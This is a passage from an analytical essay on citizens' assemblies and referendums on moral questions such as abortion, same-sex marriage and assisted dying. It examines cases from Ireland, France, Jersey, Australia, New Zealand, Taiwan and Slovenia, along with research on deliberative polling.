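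Elkink and colleagues conclude that the Assembly "undoubtedly" improved the information voters had and contributed to the decisive result. An exit poll cannot support that conclusion, because it questions each person only once, after voting. It shows who knew about the Assembly and how they voted, but not whether they learned about it before making up their minds. People who had wanted the ban repealed for years had good reason to follow the Assembly, and even more reason to remember it after it agreed with them.

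People who follow politics closely may also have been more likely both to know about the Assembly and to vote yes. The researchers wanted to control for general political knowledge but could not, because those questions went to a different third of the sample. In their 2015 survey, people who knew more about the referendum were much more likely to vote yes.

The study may also count some hostility to the Assembly as ignorance of it. One statement in the quiz was that only citizens who favoured repeal were represented in the Assembly. This is false, so anyone who agreed with it lost a point. But opponents of abortion had spent a year saying that the Assembly was biased, and a No voter who believed them would have scored lower for that reason.

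The null result for trust is also hard to reconcile with the idea that voters took the Assembly's recommendation as advice from people like themselves. If they had, those who trusted the Assembly should have been more inclined to follow its advice. To find out whether the Assembly changed votes, researchers would have had to question the same people before and after they heard about it, or tell a randomly chosen group about its recommendations and compare their answers with everyone else's.

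The 2015 study has the same weakness and a less reliable sample. Of its respondents, 87% said they had voted, though turnout was 60.5%, and 71% of those said they had voted yes, though the real figure was 62%. After accounting for other factors, Elkink and colleagues found that people who knew more about the Convention were somewhat more likely to have voted yes, but no more likely to have voted.

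On the same day, 73.1% of voters rejected the Convention's proposal on the age of presidential candidates, which is also evidence that a recommendation does not carry much weight by itself.

### Members who were liberal from the start

Support for changing the abortion clause was high before the Assembly reached its conclusions. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) cites a national survey from early 2017 in which 62% wanted to repeal the clause. In the referendum 15 months later, 66.4% voted for repeal. The survey asked a slightly different question, but the similar figures make a large shift in opinion unlikely, whether from the Assembly or from the campaign.

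Farrell and colleagues also surveyed the Assembly's members. Most favoured liberalising abortion from the start, although a fair number were undecided. The group became more liberal over the five weekends, and Farrell and colleagues conclude that its final position largely matched the country's later vote.

They suggest that recruitment may have attracted more liberals than conservatives. Recruiters told people that abortion was on the agenda while press coverage of the repeal campaign was rising. They also turned away anyone who had campaigned on any of the Assembly's topics or planned to. This rule applied equally to both sides, but conservatives who felt the country was moving away from them may have been less willing to spend their weekends arguing about abortion. Other studies have found that liberals are more inclined to join such bodies.

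The shift during the weekends also has more than one possible explanation. Members may have learned things that changed their minds, or a group that already leaned one way may have pulled the others along, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarisation. Without a comparison group that didn't take part, researchers can't tell from the members' answers which happened.

How closely the Assembly matched the country depends on which of its ballots is compared with the referendum. Courant compares the 64% of members who backed abortion without restriction with the 66.4% of voters who voted yes in the referendum, but those were different questions. The ballot closest to what the public approved was the members' vote to let parliament decide the issue, which passed with only 57%.

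If the members ended up close to the public, the Assembly's most useful service may have been to tell politicians what the public would accept. Elkink and colleagues make a similar point. They note that many people doubted the Assembly was representative when it voted, and they think the referendum showed that social conservatism had faded well before political and media elites noticed.

### What became of the other recommendations

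Accounts of the Irish assemblies usually focus on marriage and abortion, but Doyle and Walsh traced every recommendation by the Convention and the 2016–18 Assembly that would have needed a change to the constitution. Of the 28 they found, three had led to an amendment by 2020, those on same-sex marriage, abortion and blasphemy. Some of the others show how little members' support had to do with whether a recommendation led to an amendment.

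| Body | Proposal | Members in favour | Result by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Allow same-sex marriage | 79% | Voters approved it, 2015 |
| Convention | Replace the blasphemy offence with one of inciting religious hatred | 53% | Government proposed only removing blasphemy; voters approved, 2018 |
| Assembly | Let parliament legislate on abortion | 57% | Voters approved it, 2018 |
| Convention | Lower the minimum age for presidential candidates | 50% | Voters rejected it, 2015 |
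| Convention | Elect at least five members of parliament per constituency | 86% | Government rejected it |
| Convention | Strengthen economic, social and cultural rights | 85% | Government sent it to a committee, which held no hearings |
| Convention | Let citizens abroad vote for president | 78% | Government planned a referendum, then did not hold it |
| Convention | Let citizens' petitions trigger referendums | 78% | Government rejected it |
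| Assembly | Allow more than two options in a referendum | 76% | Government had not replied |

Doyle and Walsh attribute the pattern to the way the constitution is amended. Both houses of parliament must pass an amendment before the people vote on it, and the government usually controls parliament. So a recommendation cannot reach a referendum unless the governing majority is willing to take it up. The three that succeeded all concerned subjects already in dispute among campaigners, politicians and courts, and contained nothing the majority strongly opposed. Governments disliked new constitutional text that judges might interpret in unexpected ways, new spending commitments, and anything that weakened parliament's power. Letting citizens start referendums would have weakened that power, while the abortion amendment increased it.

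Three successes are a thin basis for a general rule, and it is easier to tell in hindsight which proposals a government strongly opposed. But the argument does explain why some of the Convention's more popular proposals failed. Doyle and Walsh think it would be "somewhat too blunt" to say the assemblies made no difference, because both public and elite opinion changed after the abortion Assembly. Even a rejected recommendation could force ministers to explain themselves in public, as it did when they turned down the proposal on economic rights, although they left several others unanswered.

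Courant doubts that there is an "Irish model" for other countries to copy. The Convention and the Assembly had different kinds of members, and the Convention could choose two of its own topics while the Assembly could choose none. In both cases, politicians decided whether to set the body up, what it would discuss, for how long, and what happened to its recommendations. The deliberation was not obviously better than elsewhere, either. Earlier assemblies in Canada and the Netherlands spent up to a year on a single topic, while the Convention usually spent a weekend on each.

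Courant also asks whether people would call Ireland a model if its assemblies had advised against same-sex marriage and abortion, and admits having favoured both beforehand. That is a fair challenge to many of the assemblies' admirers, who ought to be willing to praise the Irish procedure even when it produces an answer they dislike.

### The defeats of March 2024

The whole sequence soon ended in defeat over Article 41.2 of the constitution, which recognises the support that a woman gives the state by "her life within the home". It also says that the state shall try to ensure that economic need does not force mothers to work at the expense of their duties there. In 2013 the Convention voted by 88% to change the article. In 2018 the government proposed deleting it, but a parliamentary committee insisted on examining the plan first. Parliament then set up a Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality,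 again with 99 citizens, which began work in January 2020.

In 2021 the new Assembly recommended replacing the clause with wording that applied equally to men and women and obliged the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The Assembly also wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage. A parliamentary committee later drafted text that kept the duty to take reasonable measures.

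The government's version was weaker. Its care amendment covered only care that family members give one another, and said the state would "strive to support" it. Its family amendment was closer to the Assembly's aim. It extended protection to families founded on "other durable relationships", a phrase the Assembly had not proposed. Four years earlier, Doyle and Walsh had described this reluctance to accept new spending commitments and judicially enforceable text.

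On 8 March 2024, 67.69% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.93% rejected the care amendment, the largest No vote in any Irish referendum (RTÉ, 2024). The three government parties, Sinn Féin and most of the rest of the opposition had backed both proposals (The Irish Times, *Have your say*, 2024). Turnout was just over 44% (eolas Magazine, *No-no*), about 20 points lower than in the abortion referendum.

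The political scientist Michael Gallagher put much of the blame on a half-hearted Yes campaign. In *Post referendum reflections* (2024), he writes that many Yes campaigners stressed that the wording wasn't what they really wanted and called it better than nothing. All the conviction seemed to be on the No side. The Yes votes on the two proposals had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Gallagher thinks it unlikely that many people rejected one and accepted the other.

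The government's changes to the wording can therefore explain only part of the defeat. The care amendment moved further from the Assembly's recommendation and lost by more, which is consistent with the changes having put voters off. But its No vote was only six points higher, and the family amendment, which stayed closer to the recommendation, still lost by more than two to one. Some No voters must have objected to the principle or to the uncertainty, and a stronger duty on the state might have put off others. The delay may also have hurt. Nearly three years passed between the Assembly's report and the vote, compared with 11 months on abortion, so voters may have forgotten that the proposals came from citizens.

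Ipsos B&A's *Referendum Voter Survey* (2024) asked people after the vote how they had voted on each proposal and why, how well they understood the issues, and where they had got their information. People who voted no were under-represented, which Ipsos B&A thinks was probably because they were more likely to refuse an interview. The survey's reasons for voting no therefore come from people who were willing to discuss them, and those who refused may have had different reasons. The Electoral Commission (2024), the independent body that explains referendums to the public, later made five recommendations to the government, the first about how it publishes proposed amendments.

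The 2024 votes also limit Doyle and Walsh's explanation. They had noted that no amendment had ever passed when the main opposition party opposed it. In 2024 the government and the main opposition party, Sinn Féin, both supported the amendments, and voters still rejected them. Support from politicians may be necessary to change the constitution, but it clearly isn't enough, even when a citizens' assembly backs the proposal.

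Some recommendations need only an ordinary law, so they can't be defeated in a referendum, but they still need a government willing to act. In 2023 the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use recommended treating possession of drugs for personal use mainly as a health matter. A parliamentary committee backed decriminalising possession in October 2024, shortly before a general election ended its work. When a new committee took up the subject in 2025, possession was still a criminal offence.

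## What happens when a country uses only an assembly, or only a vote?

Ireland used both a citizens' assembly and a referendum, but other countries have used only one. France and Jersey asked randomly selected citizens about assisted dying and left the decision to parliament. Australia, New Zealand, Taiwan and Slovenia held popular votes on same-sex marriage or assisted dying without convening an assembly first.

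### France: 184 citizens and a long wait

In 2022 President Emmanuel Macron committed to changing French law on the end of life. Doctors could already keep a dying patient sedated until death, but they could not supply or inject a drug to end the patient's life. That September the national ethics committee concluded that France could ethically allow this if it also improved palliative care, which relieves the pain and distress of seriously ill people. Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which advises the government and parliament, organised it.

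The prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked the assembly whether the arrangements for supporting people at the end of life suited the different situations they faced, or whether changes were needed. Her question did not mention assisted dying, so members were free to answer that the law was fine and hospitals needed more money. Opponents of assisted dying could take part without accepting that it was the solution. Still, everybody knew what had prompted the question, and Macron had already said which outcome he favoured.

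Recruiters called randomly generated phone numbers and filled quotas for sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation, according to the members' final report, *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023). CESE paid members for their time and covered travel, hotels and childcare. The 184 citizens met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023, almost three times as long as Ireland's Assembly spent on abortion. They report that nobody withdrew, whereas many of Ireland's unpaid members left. Payment may have helped, but the French members also had only one topic and met over only four months. Not all of them attended every session, and a government information page, vie-publique.fr's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), counted 167 members at the February vote.

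Members heard nearly 70 speakers, including doctors, nurses, patients' groups, philosophers, leaders of five religious communities, and people who worked with assisted dying laws in Belgium, Oregon and Quebec. Fact-checkers were there to answer factual questions quickly. On the third weekend, the heads of the country's main palliative care society and its main right-to-die association debated each other. Members worked in groups of different sizes, which organisers reshuffled at random each session, and later in groups that shared an opinion.

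### What the members agreed on

Among the members, 97% wanted better support for the dying, and 82% thought the existing arrangements did not suit every situation. Of those voting, 76% supported allowing "active assistance in dying" and 23% opposed it. The French term covers both assisted suicide, in which patients take the lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which a doctor or nurse gives it.

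Opposition seems to have grown towards the end. In February, 75% voted yes and only 19% no, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*. The Yes share hardly changed after that, which suggests that most undecided members eventually voted no.

The members also voted on what form the assistance should take. Forty per cent wanted patients to choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia, and 28% wanted assisted suicide with euthanasia only as an exception. A further 10% wanted assisted suicide alone, 3% wanted euthanasia alone, and 18% opposed any assistance. The report adds the first two groups together to give a 68% majority for combining both methods. That total is accurate, but the two groups disagreed about how much doctors should do. If the options are ordered from most restrictive to most permissive, 56% of members (18% + 10%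 + 28%) wanted to go no further than assisted suicide with an exception for euthanasia. The most popular option therefore went further than most members wanted. Parliament eventually chose the narrower combination.

On this ballot, only 18% ticked the box for opposing any assistance, although 23% had voted no on the principle. Some opponents must have abstained or picked the form they disliked least. That is sensible if the law is likely to change anyway, but it means the ballots on details included the preferences of people who didn't want the law at all.

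### Leaving the disagreement in the report

The French members decided not to seek a single compromise. Their report gives seven arguments for active assistance in dying and five against, at similar length. Opponents argued that few people knew about the existing law and hospitals applied it poorly, that vulnerable patients could feel they were a burden, and that any legal conditions would seem unfair to the people they excluded and would gradually be dropped.

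Members then sorted themselves into eight opinion groups. The first wanted only the full application of existing law, and the last wanted assisted suicide and euthanasia available without medical conditions. Each group wrote its own part of the report. The group opposed to any change described what had persuaded some of its members, many of whom had arrived without a settled view. They cited the reluctance of doctors and nurses to cause death, examples from abroad that did not reassure them, and advocates whose arguments seemed too simple. Members drew up 19 possible sets of rules and voted on them, according to CESE's *Rapport de la Convention Citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023). The aim was to show parliament how far members' support went.

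According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert*, 92% approved the report. Since 23% had opposed assisted dying, at least 15% of voters must have both opposed it and approved a report that recommended it, if roughly the same people voted each time. They had lost the main vote but could still endorse the report because it included their reasons.

When a report sets out eight positions, politicians can quote whichever one suits them. The members could not agree on whether minors should qualify for assisted dying, whether death had to be near, or whether psychological suffering should count, so Parliament had to settle the hardest parts of the law.

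### Three years in parliament

The day after the Convention ended, Macron promised a bill by the end of summer 2023 (CESE's *Convention Citoyenne fin de vie* (2023)). The government did not present one until spring 2024, and it lapsed that June when Macron dissolved the National Assembly, the lower house. Olivier Falorni, a centrist member who had long campaigned for the change, then took it up as his own bill.

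France's National Assembly passed the assisted dying bill four times (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir*, 2026). Support fell from 305 votes in May 2025 to 299 in February 2026 and 291 at the final vote that July (Jurnalul, *Franța adoptă legea eutanasiei*), with 241 members against. The Senate, which has a right-wing majority, had rejected the bill three times (Bir, *French parliament approves controversial assisted dying bill*, 2026), but the constitution let the National Assembly have the last word.

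The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, whose government included both supporters and opponents of the bill, then referred it to the Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution. He asked the Council to look at the time patients have to change their minds, the position of adults under legal protection, and the clause letting staff refuse to take part (info.gouv.fr). On 14 August 2026 the Council upheld the law with three reservations. Under these, nobody may force a pharmacist to help prepare or supply the drug, and a private institution may refuse to allow the procedure on its premises. The palliative care society whose head had debated before the Convention noted that the reservations matched warnings it gave in July, but regretted that the Council rejected its criticisms of what it considered serious gaps in the law (SFAP's *Aide à mourir* (2026)).

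Macron signed the law on 18 August. Nobody can use it yet, because the government still has to issue decrees and the national health authority has to decide which drugs doctors may use (AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026)). The government is aiming for early 2027, shortly before the next presidential election, according to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026).

The law allows assisted suicide for adults who have a serious, incurable and life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase, and whose suffering is unbearable or resists treatment. A doctor or nurse may give the drug only if the patient physically cannot take it. KIRO 7's *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill* reports that psychological suffering alone does not qualify, and that lawmakers excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders or with neurodegenerative diseases such as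 Alzheimer's. The law is close to the median Convention member's position and far from that of the 22% who wanted no medical requirements.

It is hard to credit the Convention with the law, though. Macron had committed himself before it met, and polls had long shown large majorities for change. Parliament was also more divided than the Convention, with only 55% of those voting for or against supporting the final text, compared with the Convention's 76%. The law was referred to the Constitutional Council five times, an unusually high number (Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron*). Since there was no referendum, a future government could repeal the law without defying a popular vote.

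### Jersey's jury of 23

Jersey, a self-governing island of about 100,000 people between England and France, used a much smaller body. In 2021 its government asked a citizens' jury whether the island should permit assisted dying and, if so, under what circumstances. The 23 jurors met online ten times between March and May. Eighteen (78%) said assisted dying should be available to adult residents who had a terminal illness or were suffering unbearably.

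That November, parliament agreed to the principle, and officials then spent more than two years consulting on how it could work. In May 2024 members voted to draft a law for people with a terminal illness, but rejected the second route, for people with unbearable suffering from a condition that would not kill them. Parliament had accepted the jury's answer to the first half of the question and about half of its answer to the second.

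Jersey's parliament passed the law in February 2026 by 32 votes to 16 (Isle of Man Today, *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*), and it received royal assent in July (Bailey 2026, *Jersey’s assisted dying law granted Royal Assent ahead of planned 2027 launch*). Applicants must have no more than six months to live, or 12 if they have a neurodegenerative disease. They must also have lived in Jersey for a year, and an independent body must review each case. The service cannot open before September 2027 (Mondaq, *Jersey Assisted Dying Legislation*), more than six years after the jury voted.

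Opponents have continued their challenge. Lawyers for Care Not Killing, a British campaign group, wrote to Jersey's attorney general and the UK justice ministry arguing that the law breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because doctors could check for coercion just by asking patients whether anyone had coerced them (Christian Today's *Disappointment as Jersey becomes first part of British Isles*).

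A jury this small is a weak guide to public opinion, since one juror changing sides would have moved the result by more than four percentage points. But Jersey's jury gave politicians a reason to begin and a written set of conditions to argue over. The Isle of Man's parliament, which did not use a jury, passed an assisted dying bill before Jersey's and is still waiting for royal assent. That delay is little evidence about juries, because it came from the justice ministry's concerns about human rights safeguards.

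### Australia's survey by post

Australia's constitution allowed parliament to legalise same-sex marriage without a popular vote. But the governing coalition of Liberals and Nationals was divided, and in 2015 the prime minister, Tony Abbott, proposed putting the question to the people instead of letting his members vote freely in parliament. Malcolm Turnbull, who replaced him a month later, kept the policy although he supported same-sex marriage.

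The Senate refused to authorise a national vote, in part because Labor, the Greens and many gay and lesbian campaigners thought the campaign would do harm. In August 2017 ministers instead told the national statistics office to run a voluntary postal survey, which needed no new law. Opponents challenged the survey in the High Court and lost.

The government wrote the survey question, "Should the law be changed to allow same-sex couples to marry?", and voters saw no bill. By the time the result came out, two competing bills were in circulation. They differed over how far people with religious objections could refuse to serve same-sex weddings, which the survey did not ask about.

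Much of the No campaign was about issues other than marriage. Its first television advertisement featured mothers worried about what schools would teach children about gender. Supporters of same-sex marriage replied that the survey was only about marriage, but with no bill to point to, they could only offer assurances. Parliament passed a law against vilification and intimidation for the length of the campaign.

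On 15 November the statistics office announced that 61.6% had voted yes. 79.5% of eligible voters had returned the form, which is very high for a voluntary ballot. Every state and territory had a Yes majority, though 17 of the 150 parliamentary constituencies did not. Parliament adopted the bill with narrower religious exemptions on 7 December, with a handful of votes against in the lower house, and the law is still in place. An advisory vote on a principle worked smoothly here because members of parliament had said they would respect it and a cross-party group had a bill ready.

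### What the campaign did to the people it was about

The people whose marriages were in question had to live through three months of public argument about them. Researchers tried to measure how this affected them, though some studies were better designed than others.

The largest survey came from the National LGBTI Health Alliance and the Australia Institute, a think tank. Most of the roughly 9,500 respondents found the debate very stressful, and they reported more than twice as many verbal and physical assaults in the three months after the announcement as in the six months before. But respondents chose to take part, so people with bad experiences were probably over-represented, and they had to recall the earlier months from memory.

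Verrelli, White and colleagues (2019), in *Minority stress, social support, and the mental health of lesbian, gay, and bisexual Australians*, questioned about 1,300 people during the postal survey. Those who saw negative messages about same-sex marriage more often had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress, but this link was weaker among people whose friends and family supported same-sex marriage. The study questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the messages or the distress came first, and people who are already anxious may notice hostile messages more. The weaker link among people with supportive friends and family fits the view that the messages caused some of the distress.

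In *Structural stigma and the health and wellbeing of Australian LGB populations*, Perales and Todd (2018) combined the survey results for each constituency with a national household study. Gay, lesbian and bisexual people had worse mental health and lower life satisfaction in places with more No voters, even after allowing for other differences between residents. This is good evidence that living among people who disapprove of you is bad for your health. It doesn't show how much harm the vote added, because the disapproval existed before the vote.

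The strongest study design comes from the United States, where voters in a number of states banned same-sex marriage in 2004 and 2005. *The Impact of Institutional Discrimination on Psychiatric Disorders* (Hatzenbuehler, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2010) used national interviews with the same 34,653 people before and after the bans. Among gay, lesbian and bisexual people in the states with bans, mood disorders such as depression rose by more than a third. They did not rise significantly among gay, lesbian and bisexual people in other states, and heterosexuals in the states with bans had no comparable increase. The gay, lesbian and bisexual people facing bans had both lived through a campaign and lost the vote, so the study cannot separate the harm of the campaign from the harm of the result.

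Holding an assembly first doesn't spare people this distress. After Ireland's 2015 referendum, Dane, Short and Healy (2016) surveyed more than 1,600 LGBTI people for *Swimming with Sharks*. Most described anger and distress at the No campaign, even though their side had won. These respondents were also volunteers. Together, the studies make it likely that such campaigns cause distress to the minority concerned, but they don't establish how much or for how long.

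An assembly can also expose people to hurtful arguments, but in a room with a facilitator rather than on billboards. Assisted dying campaigns may frighten disabled people in a similar way, but researchers have studied them much less.

### New Zealand: voting on a finished law

New Zealand's parliament wrote its assisted dying law before putting it to voters. David Seymour, the only MP from the small free-market ACT party, introduced the bill, which passed its final vote in November 2019 by 69 to 51. New Zealand First, a populist party in the governing coalition, had made its support conditional on a referendum, so parliament had added a clause that the act would take effect only if a majority of voters approved it.

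The question on the ballot in October 2020 was "Do you support the End of Life Choice Act 2019 coming into force?" Voters could read the Act's exact conditions. To be eligible for assisted dying, a person had to be an adult with a terminal illness likely to cause death within six months, in an advanced state of physical decline, suffering unbearably, and able to make an informed decision. Supporters of assisted dying who thought these rules too loose or too strict could vote no, though those who thought them too strict had an obvious reason to accept the Act anyway.

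Although the text was available, polling done for opponents of the act suggested that many voters wrongly thought it would legalise switching off life support, which was already lawful. The campaign was also fairly quiet, because the vote took place on the same day as a general election dominated by the pandemic, and a referendum on cannabis got more attention.

The result was 65.1% in favour and 33.7% against, with the rest of the ballots unclear. About 82% of enrolled voters took part in the election. The act came into force automatically in November 2021, a year after the official result, so politicians had no room to reinterpret the vote. Assisted deaths have taken place under the act since then.

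Parliament had also invited written submissions on the bill and received more than 39,000, about nine in ten of them opposed. Less than three years later, nearly two-thirds of voters approved the law. Open invitations attract the people who feel most strongly, so governments need a lottery or a ballot to find out what the country as a whole thinks.

Voters rejected the cannabis proposal on the same day, by 50.7% to 48.4%. Parliament had not passed the draft cannabis bill, and the outgoing government had promised only to introduce it. The result fits the idea that a finished law reassures people. But cannabis was also less popular than assisted dying to begin with, so one pair of votes cannot show how much each factor mattered.

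### Taiwan: a vote against a court ruling

In May 2017 Taiwan's constitutional court ruled that barring same-sex couples from marrying was unconstitutional, and gave the legislature two years to fix the law. Conservative Christian groups and their allies responded by petitioning for referendums, which had recently become much easier to call. Campaigners for same-sex marriage answered with their own petitions, and each side wrote its own questions.

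On 24 November 2018, alongside local elections, voters therefore faced several overlapping questions on the same subject. A majority of 72.5% agreed that marriage in the Civil Code, the main body of private law, should be between a man and a woman, and 61.1% agreed that the state should protect same-sex couples' lives together in some way other than changing the Civil Code. Voters rejected the campaigners' proposal to open marriage in the Civil Code to same-sex couples by 67.3% to 32.7%. Turnout was about 55%.

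The campaign was bitter. Conservative groups had far more money, and false claims circulated widely online, including one that same-sex marriage would bring a flood of foreigners with HIV to use Taiwan's health insurance. *Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Referendums on the Suicidal Ideation Rate* (Lin, Ko et al., 2019) compared two online surveys, one from almost two years before the vote and one from the week after it. A larger proportion of non-heterosexual respondents reported suicidal thoughts in the second survey. The size of the rise is uncertain because different people answered each survey, and the most upset people may have been more likely to respond after the defeat.

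A referendum on ordinary legislation could not override the court. To respect both the ruling and the vote, the government had the legislature pass a separate act that let same-sex couples marry without amending the Civil Code. It passed in May 2019, a week before the deadline. Conservative groups accused the government of cheating. Supporters of marriage equality complained that the act gave couples fewer rights, particularly over adoption, and the legislature corrected this in 2023.

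The 2018 votes were therefore followed in form but not in substance. In the government's own polls, support for same-sex marriage then rose from 37% in 2018 to 69% in 2024. People may have seen that the change they feared did them no harm. If so, the votes measured what people expected from an untried reform, and those expectations poorly predicted what they would think of it once it was in place.

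### Slovenia: yes, then no

Slovenia held two votes on assisted dying within 18 months. After parliament rejected a bill that campaigners had submitted with 5,000 signatures, the largest governing party, the liberal Freedom Movement, called an advisory referendum. On 9 June 2024, the day of the European elections, 54.9% of voters supported adopting a law on the right to assistance in voluntarily ending one's life, on a turnout of about 41%.

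Parliament passed such a law in July 2025 by 50 votes to 34. It covered mentally competent adults who were terminally ill or suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and excluded suffering caused by mental illness alone. Opponents then used a Slovenian rule that lets 40,000 citizens force a binding vote on a new law. Aleš Primc, a conservative activist who had led earlier campaigns against same-sex marriage, ran the petition. The Catholic Church backed the campaign, and the country's doctors' association opposed the law. Campaigners argued that the state should provide proper palliative care before it offered assisted dying.

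On 23 November 2025, 53.4% voted against the law, with turnout again at about 41%. Under Slovenian rules, voters can reject a law only if a majority votes no and the No votes amount to at least a fifth of the electorate. The No votes narrowly passed that threshold, at about 22% of the electorate. For a year, Parliament could not adopt a law that contradicted the result.

Support fell by about eight points between the votes. Some people may have favoured assisted dying but not this law. In 2024 voters could imagine a law with the safeguards they wanted, while in 2025 opponents could attack particular clauses. Turnout could also explain the fall. The Yes side in 2024 made up about 23% of the electorate, and the No side in 2025 about 22%. Nearly three-fifths of the electorate stayed home both times, so the two majorities could have contained almost entirely different people, none of whom changed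 their minds. Only surveys that followed the same voters through both campaigns could show which explanation is right.

Australia also asked voters about a principle and had no trouble afterwards. The Yes side won more than 60% of the vote on a turnout of nearly 80%, which left room to lose some supporters over details, unlike Slovenia's 55%.

A referendum result may not last either. In December 2015, 63% of Slovenian voters rejected same-sex marriage, but in 2022 the constitutional court ruled that the ban was discriminatory, and parliament then legalised same-sex marriage.

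### The cases side by side

| Case | Who framed the question | Did voters see a finished law? | How the campaign ran | Did the result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, convention, 2022–23 | Prime minister, without mentioning assisted dying | No public vote | No campaign; 27 days of hearings, then a long fight in parliament | Largely; narrower law signed in 2026, not yet in operation |
| Jersey, jury, 2021 | Government | No public vote | No campaign; ten online sessions, then official consultations | Partly; 2026 law covers terminal illness only, service due from late 2027 |
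| Australia, postal survey, 2017 | Government | No | Heated; No side focused on schools and gender | Yes; law passed within a month |
| New Zealand, referendum, 2020 | Parliament | Yes | Quiet, in the shadow of an election; some confusion about the act | Yes; in force since 2021 |
| Taiwan, referendums, 2018 | Campaigners on both sides, by petition | No | Bitter, with false claims online | In form only; same-sex couples could marry from 2019 |
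| Slovenia, advisory referendum, 2024 | Parliament, at the request of the largest governing party | No | Overlapped with European elections | No; voters rejected the resulting law |
| Slovenia, binding referendum, 2025 | Parliament wrote the law; opponents forced the vote | Yes | Organised opposition from religious groups and doctors | So far; parliament could not pass a contrary law for a year |

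These countries were chosen because their votes or assemblies became well known or because something went wrong, so they can't show how often each method succeeds. They also differ in how popular the reform already was, what the constitution required, and whether politicians wanted it to pass, which are probably the factors that matter most. A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. New Zealand and Australia got durable laws on moral questions without an assembly, so an assembly isn't necessary. France got a law after an assembly without a referendum, but it took three years and parliament was divided at the end. Slovenia's two votes come closest to a controlled comparison because the country and the subject stayed the same, but even there the turnout leaves two possible explanations. None of the cases can show what an assembly would have done for Slovenia. A hundred citizens working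 through the safeguards in 2024 might have produced a law that survived in 2025, or they might have advised parliament not to write one.

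## Does deliberation bring people closer on moral questions?

Deliberation often changes people's minds, but that doesn't necessarily bring them closer together. If a supporter and an opponent of legal abortion each persuade the other, they disagree as much as before. People can also come closer without agreeing. After talking, the two might still vote differently but realise that they disagree about when a foetus begins to matter morally, and that they both care about women. Theorists of democracy call this meta-agreement, meaning agreement on what the disagreement is about.

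Most deliberation experiments have measured changes of opinion on policies such as taxes, schools and energy. Very few have asked participants a purely moral question, so much of the evidence comes from political disputes that involve a moral question.

### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

Cass Sunstein expects discussion among like-minded people to make them more extreme. His idea of group polarisation could explain the leftward drift of Ireland's Assembly. In 2005 he and two colleagues tested it in Colorado with about sixty people in small groups, with liberals from Boulder in some and conservatives from Colorado Springs in others. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and members privately recorded their views before and after. Liberal groups mostly became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative. Opinions within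 each group grew more alike, and disagreement between the two cities increased.

Sunstein argues that this happens because members of a like-minded group hear many arguments for their own side and few against it, and because they adjust their views to match one another's.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to counter both. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring some of them together for a weekend, and then repeat the survey. Participants read briefing papers that experts from opposing sides have checked, talk in mixed groups with a trained moderator, and put questions to panels of experts who disagree. They never vote as a group, and give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

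Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants and a control group of 844 people who did not attend rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats began far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The parties finished closer together on 22 of these, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the shifts as statistically significant. The control group hardly moved. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

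When the parties drew closer, it was usually because one had moved towards the other. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to it rose from 58% to 75%. The gap between the parties' average ratings narrowed from 3.75 points to 2.33 because Republicans moved further in the same direction. On a government savings bond for every newborn, Democrats moved further. Their support fell from 62% to 21%, while Republican support fell from 15% to 5%.

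What a country owes to refugees is partly a moral question, so people evidently can change their views a lot on such questions in a weekend. But the ratings don't show whether a Republican changed his because he learned how the government screens refugees or because he came to think that their needs had a stronger claim on him.

Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. These ratings were still low, but the control group's changed by less than a point.

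In a note on their follow-up surveys, Fishkin and colleagues report that some of the effects faded, but that participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, describes the more moderate attitudes as a short-run effect and asks students why people went back to their old views.

Unlike a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly ends with collective votes and a report, so members have more reason to go along with the majority, though a secret ballot reduces that pressure. Fishkin also developed the method he is evaluating, and people who agree to spend a weekend talking politics with strangers may be unusually willing to listen.

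### Catholics and Protestants in Omagh

Northern Ireland is a harder place to try this, since many Catholics and Protestants live apart and most send their children to different schools. On 27 January 2007, a random sample of parents from both communities met to discuss the future of local schools in Omagh, where a bomb had killed 29 people less than nine years earlier. According to Stanford's *Deliberative Polling on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland*, it was the first deliberative poll in a deeply divided society. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) explains that such an event might fail because the two sides might not trust each other or listen with an open mind, and each might treat the other's arguments as cover for its own interests.

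After deliberating, Catholic and Protestant parents thought better of one another but were no keener on educating their children together. In ARK's *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018), the share of Catholics who thought Protestants were open to reason rose from 33% to 56%, and the share of Protestants who thought the same of Catholics rose from 37% to 46%. More people in each community also called the other trustworthy. Support for more integrated schools, which teach both communities together, was already high and slipped from 72% to 69%.

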